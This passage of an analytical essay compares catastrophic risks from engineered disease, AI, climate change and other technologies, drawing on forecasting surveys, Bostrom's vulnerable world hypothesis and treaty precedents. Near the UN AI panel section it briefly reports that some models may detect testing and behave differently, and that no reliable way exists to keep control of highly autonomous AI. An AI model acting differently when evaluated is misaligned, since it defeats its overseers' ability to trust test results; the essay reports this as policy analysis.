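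Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about engineered pandemics, where their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives several reasons to treat both sets of estimates with caution. Only seven biology specialists answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited experts partly from groups that study existential risk, whose members were likely to be worried already. Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows whether it extends to 2100.

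The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered disease would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, or roughly a 0.7 per cent chance of one each year, although they were less worried about the larger disaster. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI system releasing a disease.

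Later studies have not resolved this disagreement. In 2023 AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent. There is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates, because in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress by even more than the specialists did.

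### Measured harm and guessed harm

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which would be about 820 million people today. Multiplying this number by the estimated chance of a catastrophe and dividing by the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 gives the following minimum figures for expected deaths per year.

| | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths a year |
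|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease, superforecasters | 0.8% | 84,000 |
| Engineered disease, specialists | 3% | 315,000 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 224,000 |
| AI, specialists | 12% | 1.3 million |

Of the four figures, one is below the range of 200,000 to a million deaths a year from climate change, two are within it and one is above it. By this measure the dangers are broadly similar in size, but that conclusion depends entirely on forecasts that nobody can check for decades. The comparison also slightly understates the danger from climate change, because the range leaves out its worst cases.

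Even combining the forecasts is difficult. Specialists put the chance of extinction from an engineered disease at 1 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent. For someone who trusts both groups equally, the ordinary average is about 0.5 per cent, which the superforecasters' estimate barely affects. The geometric average is 0.1 per cent, ten times lower than one estimate and ten times higher than the other, and equal to Ord's figure for climate change. Both methods are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of five.

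The three estimates of heat deaths differ by only 11 per cent, and researchers can test them against death records every summer, which they cannot do for a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic. But estimates of the economic loss from 1 °C of warming differ about as much as those of a catastrophe from AI.

An average also leaves out a difference that matters to governments. Heat deaths recur every year, and officials can reduce them with warnings, shade and cooling. An AI catastrophe might never happen, but if it did, there might be no government left to respond. Even if they agreed on every number, someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering this decade could reasonably put climate change first, and someone who cares mainly about human survival could put AI first.

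### What 1,105 people told the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks by their average severity score and gives no probabilities. In August and September 2025, 1,105 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the likely severity of up to 33 risks, from one to seven, over the next two years and the next ten.

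| | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of species and ecosystems | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to the earth's natural systems | 24 | 3 |
| Harmful effects of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Harmful effects of other frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |
| Economic confrontation between states | 1 | 19 |

Environmental risks take the first three places on the ten-year list. AI rises further from the short-term list to the ten-year list than any other risk, while other frontier technologies rank last in the short term. The World Economic Forum's 2024 report included biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and brain–computer interfaces in that category, and the Forum says it has kept its definitions broadly consistent.

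The definitions make the ranking hard to use for this comparison. The World Economic Forum classes climate change as a "structural force", a long-term shift that can make other risks worse, rather than as one of the 33 risks. It puts technological acceleration in the same group. The effects of climate change appear under several headings, some of which also cover damage from other causes, such as deforestation. An engineered pandemic could belong under frontier technologies, infectious disease, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Respondents under 30 ranked those weapons tenth over ten years, but respondents as a whole did not place them in the top ten.

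The survey is better evidence of what influential people worry about than of what will happen. They have become more worried about technology. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the top-ten lists for two and ten years included only two technological risks in 2022. In 2026 they had five such entries, with misinformation and weak cybersecurity each counted twice because they appeared in both lists. But opinions can change quickly. Economic confrontation between states rose eight places in the two-year ranking in a single year, after a series of trade disputes. The results are also only ranks, so they don't show whether AI, in fifth place, is slightly or much less alarming to respondents than extreme weather.

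### Official assessments

Governments' lists of threats change with their politics. In 2021 the American intelligence agencies devoted a national intelligence estimate to climate change. Their annual threat assessment of March 2025 was the first in more than a decade not to mention it. When a senator asked why, Tulsi Gabbard, the intelligence director, said the agencies had concentrated on the most direct threats. The assessment did discuss AI, mainly as part of the rivalry with China. The agencies thought China wanted to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Scientists had not found in the meantime that climate change was less dangerous, so the omission is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

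The British government assesses sudden emergencies separately from "chronic" risks, which build up over time and can make emergencies more likely. Its National Risk Register scores emergencies for likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic the highest impact score and a 5 to 25 per cent chance of occurring within five years. The government classes both climate change and AI as chronic risks. Its analysis of chronic risks, published in July 2025, describes both without ranking one above the other.

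## Should these technologies be handled as climate change has been?

Two dangers of the same size may need different treatment. Climate change comes from billions of people burning fuel, hardly any of whom contribute much individually. The carbon dioxide builds up over decades, and scientists have measured it continuously since 1958. An engineered virus might come from a single laboratory and do most of its harm within a year or two, and researchers would have little to measure beforehand.

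The two problems also differ in how many parties must cooperate. If twenty equally large countries agree to halve their emissions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its promise, they can still expect to achieve 95 per cent of the planned cut. If the same countries agree never to create a certain virus, the chance that at least one breaks its promise is 64 per cent, and a single breach may be enough to cause a disaster.

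The contrast has exceptions. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's carbon dioxide, so a few governments have a large influence on the climate too. An ice sheet could also collapse fairly abruptly, and some dangerous technologies improve gradually and in public.

### Balls from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far through luck rather than care. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated. He thinks many cities would no longer exist if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets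 of glass had been enough.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true.

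He describes four ways in which a technology could cause such devastation:

- **Easy destruction.** Individuals or small groups become able to kill on a huge scale.
- **A safe first strike.** Powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack before a rival does.
- **Many small harms.** Millions of people each profit from doing slight damage, which adds up to a catastrophe.
- **An unforeseen accident.** Responsible people use a technology after reasonable checks, and the checks turn out to be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

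The third is modeled on emissions, but Bostrom's example is an imaginary world that warms by 15 or 20 °C. He does not think the climate change that scientists expect would be bad enough to qualify.

### Where the five technologies fit

Biotechnology is the clearest candidate for making mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a disease capable of killing billions, and expects that civilisation would last only a few years in that case. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. A rate of one in a million would mean over 8,000 such people worldwide, but only about 0.13 among the 131,500 or so who took American biology degrees in 2022. The rate is a guess, but the danger depends heavily on whether the ability spreads beyond trained biologists.

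Mirror life would have been an unforeseen accident if scientists had made it before anyone worked out the danger.

AI could create an incentive to strike first, and Bostrom also describes a race in which the leading developer must either release a system before it is safe or let a less careful rival overtake it. AI that helps hackers or would-be poisoners belongs under easy destruction instead. Molecular manufacturing fits both categories, since Bostrom lists it among possible sources of a first-strike advantage, and a fabricator in every home would give dangerous abilities to small groups.

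Solar geoengineering fits the scheme badly. A powerful state might have a reason to act alone, but its aim would be to cool the planet, not to attack anyone, and the harm would probably fall far short of 1.2 billion deaths. Weitzman's free driver describes the problem better. Bostrom adds a related danger, the "unilateralist's curse". When several well-meaning governments can each act alone, the one that goes ahead is likely to be whichever has most overestimated the benefits. He also sees geoengineering as a possible protection, since warming might threaten civilisation only if geoengineering did not work.

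Neuroscience is the least dangerous of the five technologies. Bostrom does not discuss it, and no known weapon based on it comes near his threshold. But it poses the problem most like climate change, which is the gradual weakening of the chemical weapons ban. This resembles the emissions problem because each government that claims an exemption for its police does a little damage to a rule that protects everyone.

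### Cameras around every neck

Bostrom argues that only two changes would protect civilisation against most kinds of black ball: policing that stops nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and some form of global government able to settle the most dangerous disputes. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

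The name is deliberately Orwellian, and Bostrom does not say governments should build the system. A dictator could use it to crush all opposition, and a bad world government might be impossible to remove. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that mass destruction is becoming so easy and warns against relying too much on governance.

Climate policy doesn't need this kind of surveillance, because officials can fine polluters afterwards and it hardly matters if a few escape. Domestic surveillance also would not stop governments from attacking one another, and Bostrom thinks it might make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states with firm control of their people. The case for surveillance therefore rests mainly on the possibility of a cheap, extremely deadly weapon that nobody has yet invented. Bostrom's narrower suggestions, such as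 background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, would be worthwhile even if no such weapon ever appears.

### A Stern Review without the data

The 2014 Oxford brief proposed a counterpart to the Stern Review of 2006. Nicholas Stern had estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 per cent of world output every year, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent. Other economists objected that he gave too much weight to losses in the distant future, but the dispute was mostly about how to value damage that climate models had already estimated. A similar review of engineered pandemics would have to start from a probability on which specialists and superforecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred.

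A review could more usefully compare defences such as vaccine factories, air filters and checks on DNA orders. Each has a price, and vaccine factories and air filters would also help against natural diseases.

### Forty scientists

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and adopted the first climate treaty four years later. The United Nations now has a 40-member panel on AI. The General Assembly approved it by a large majority over strong American objections, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

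The members published their first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026. They conclude that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. They also find that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, though the size of this risk is poorly understood. They worry most about an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait for it.

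Climate scientists face a milder form of this dilemma because their subject changes more slowly. The concentration of carbon dioxide rises by less than 1 per cent a year. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The climate panel takes five to eight years to complete each full assessment, while the AI panel plans annual reports with shorter briefs in between. The AI panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

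Climate scientists also have better access to evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide, whereas AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely decide which results officials see. The panel adds that some models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Governments approve the main summary of each climate assessment line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. The AI panel's members serve as individuals and decide for themselves what to publish, which probably makes them faster and more candid but also easier to ignore.

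The AI panel must also keep to non-military matters under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear crises or the military side of biological and chemical misuse, which are much of what worries people about AI and international security.

### The Watchtower

Other parts of the United Nations do watch military technology. The Secretary-General reports to governments on it, for example in *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025). According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), a more continuous effort, the Science and Technology Watchtower, began on 27 October 2025 with European Union funding until 2028. UNIDIR is setting up networks of independent experts on conventional arms, nuclear weapons, and chemical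 and biological weapons, and the project also covers information technology. Solar geoengineering falls outside these areas unless somebody treats it as a weapon.

It is too early to judge the Watchtower's results. Monitoring should work best for technologies that take years of visible preparation, such as a fleet of high-altitude aircraft. It would help much less with a discovery that someone could misuse soon after publication. In Bostrom's worst case, governments would have hours or days to respond.

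### Treaties that worked and treaties that did not

Climate treaties are not an encouraging model. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990, although they would probably have risen further without the treaties.

Bostrom points to a better precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A small number of companies made those chemicals, and they could sell substitutes instead. The AI supply chain is similarly concentrated. The UN panel's members note that one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several stages, including the design of AI chips. But AI has no harmless substitute, and governments want it far more than they wanted those chemicals.

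In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2022) notes that after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of them. He thinks the biological and chemical weapons conventions were easier to negotiate because some powerful countries considered those weapons less effective than others they had. For autonomous weapons, he suggests something closer to the nuclear non-proliferation system. A few countries would be allowed the technology and would help stop its spread, and the rest would receive security guarantees in return. That might be achievable, though countries without the weapons could reasonably call it unfair.

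Trager also wants permanent international bodies that can deal with new technologies, so that governments do not have to start again each time one appears. Bess goes further and hopes for a much stronger United Nations, built in small steps over a century or more. He cites Western Europe, which went from world war to a partial union in about four decades, though even that pace would be slow for AI.

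### Can anyone hold a technology back?

All these proposals assume that governments can restrain a technology. In *Differential Technology Development*, the futurist Anders Sandberg examines a reason to doubt this, which Bostrom named the "technology completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological work more or less stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of one by 1991.

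The conjecture is almost impossible to disprove, because "eventually" has no deadline. Babbage's machine took about 170 years, and delaying a dangerous weapon for that long would be very valuable.

Sandberg surveyed past bans and found mixed results. Canada banned margarine for decades to please dairy farmers, and the American government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. Bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have mostly held, but no ban he examined was completely effective. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. By these conditions, a ban is more likely to work for some of the five technologies than for others.

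| | Large, visible equipment? | Little demand? | Few decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered diseases | No | Yes, as weapons | No |
| Training the most capable AI | Yes, for now | No | Yes, for now |
| Large-scale solar geoengineering | Yes | So far | Yes |
| Knockout chemicals | No | Fairly little | No |
| Molecular manufacturing | Probably not | No | Unknown |

Large-scale solar geoengineering looks the easiest of the three to restrain, and engineered disease the hardest. Engineering a disease takes little equipment, so restraint depends mostly on few people wanting to use one. AI is in between, but would become harder to restrain if developers learned to train powerful models on much less hardware.

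A ban can be useful even when a country breaks it. Trager points out that scientists could not admit to working on biological weapons, which probably limited how many countries developed them, although the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale.

Delaying a dangerous technology can also help. Sandberg favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If a new technology brings a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of disaster until a defence arrives 20 years later, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. Delaying the technology by ten years, without delaying the defence, cuts that to about 4.9 per cent. But a ban that also delayed the defence by ten years would only postpone the same risk. This is a difficulty in biology, where protective and dangerous research overlap.

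Climate policy offers some support for Sandberg's approach. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, which gave countries a selfish reason to burn less coal.

### The case against calling it security

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in 1990 that environmentalists should stop describing pollution and climate change as threats to national security. He wrote that armies and intelligence agencies exist to deal with deliberate violence by outsiders, while environmental damage is usually an unintended result of ordinary business, much of it at home. Security agencies also tend to be secretive and centralised, and to see another country's gain as their own loss, whereas protecting the environment requires openness and cooperation between countries. Deudney also doubted that environmental decline would cause many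 wars.

Deudney's argument applies well to laboratory accidents and to geoengineering, which can cause harm that nobody intends. It is weaker for autonomous weapons or a state's germ warfare programme, which are military threats in the ordinary sense.

In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others argued in their theory of securitisation that leaders can take exceptional measures in the name of security only if their audience accepts that survival is at stake. The measures that security language seems to justify can include secrecy, emergency powers and military control. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where people can argue about them openly. Emerging technologies add a further risk, because a government that thinks its survival depends on AI may race to build it, just as Drexler urged the United States not to fall behind in molecular manufacturing.

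Security officials do not always make things worse. During the Cold War the United States developed locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Trager notes that it shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

### Did the alarm help the climate?

Climate policy offers mixed evidence that security language brings money and urgency, which is the usual argument for using it. When the UN Security Council first debated climate change in 2007, China and many developing countries objected that it was the wrong place for the debate. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict, although 113 countries had sponsored it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 came from the ordinary climate talks.

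Security language may not persuade sceptics either. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans news articles that presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. The health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the security version seemed to anger some who already doubted climate change.

The best evidence in favour concerns energy rather than the climate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments used emergency rules to speed up permits for wind and solar power so that they could stop depending on Russian gas. The European Union installed a record amount of solar in 2023, though high gas prices would have encouraged some of this anyway. The same emergency also led Germany to bring coal-fired power stations back into use.

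Biology offers a closer comparison. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million to about $4 billion in one year. The money paid for vaccines, disease research and many new high-security laboratories. In 2009 Congress's auditors warned that no single agency was responsible for overseeing the expansion. The new laboratories also gave more people the kind of access that, according to the FBI, the sender of the letters had used.
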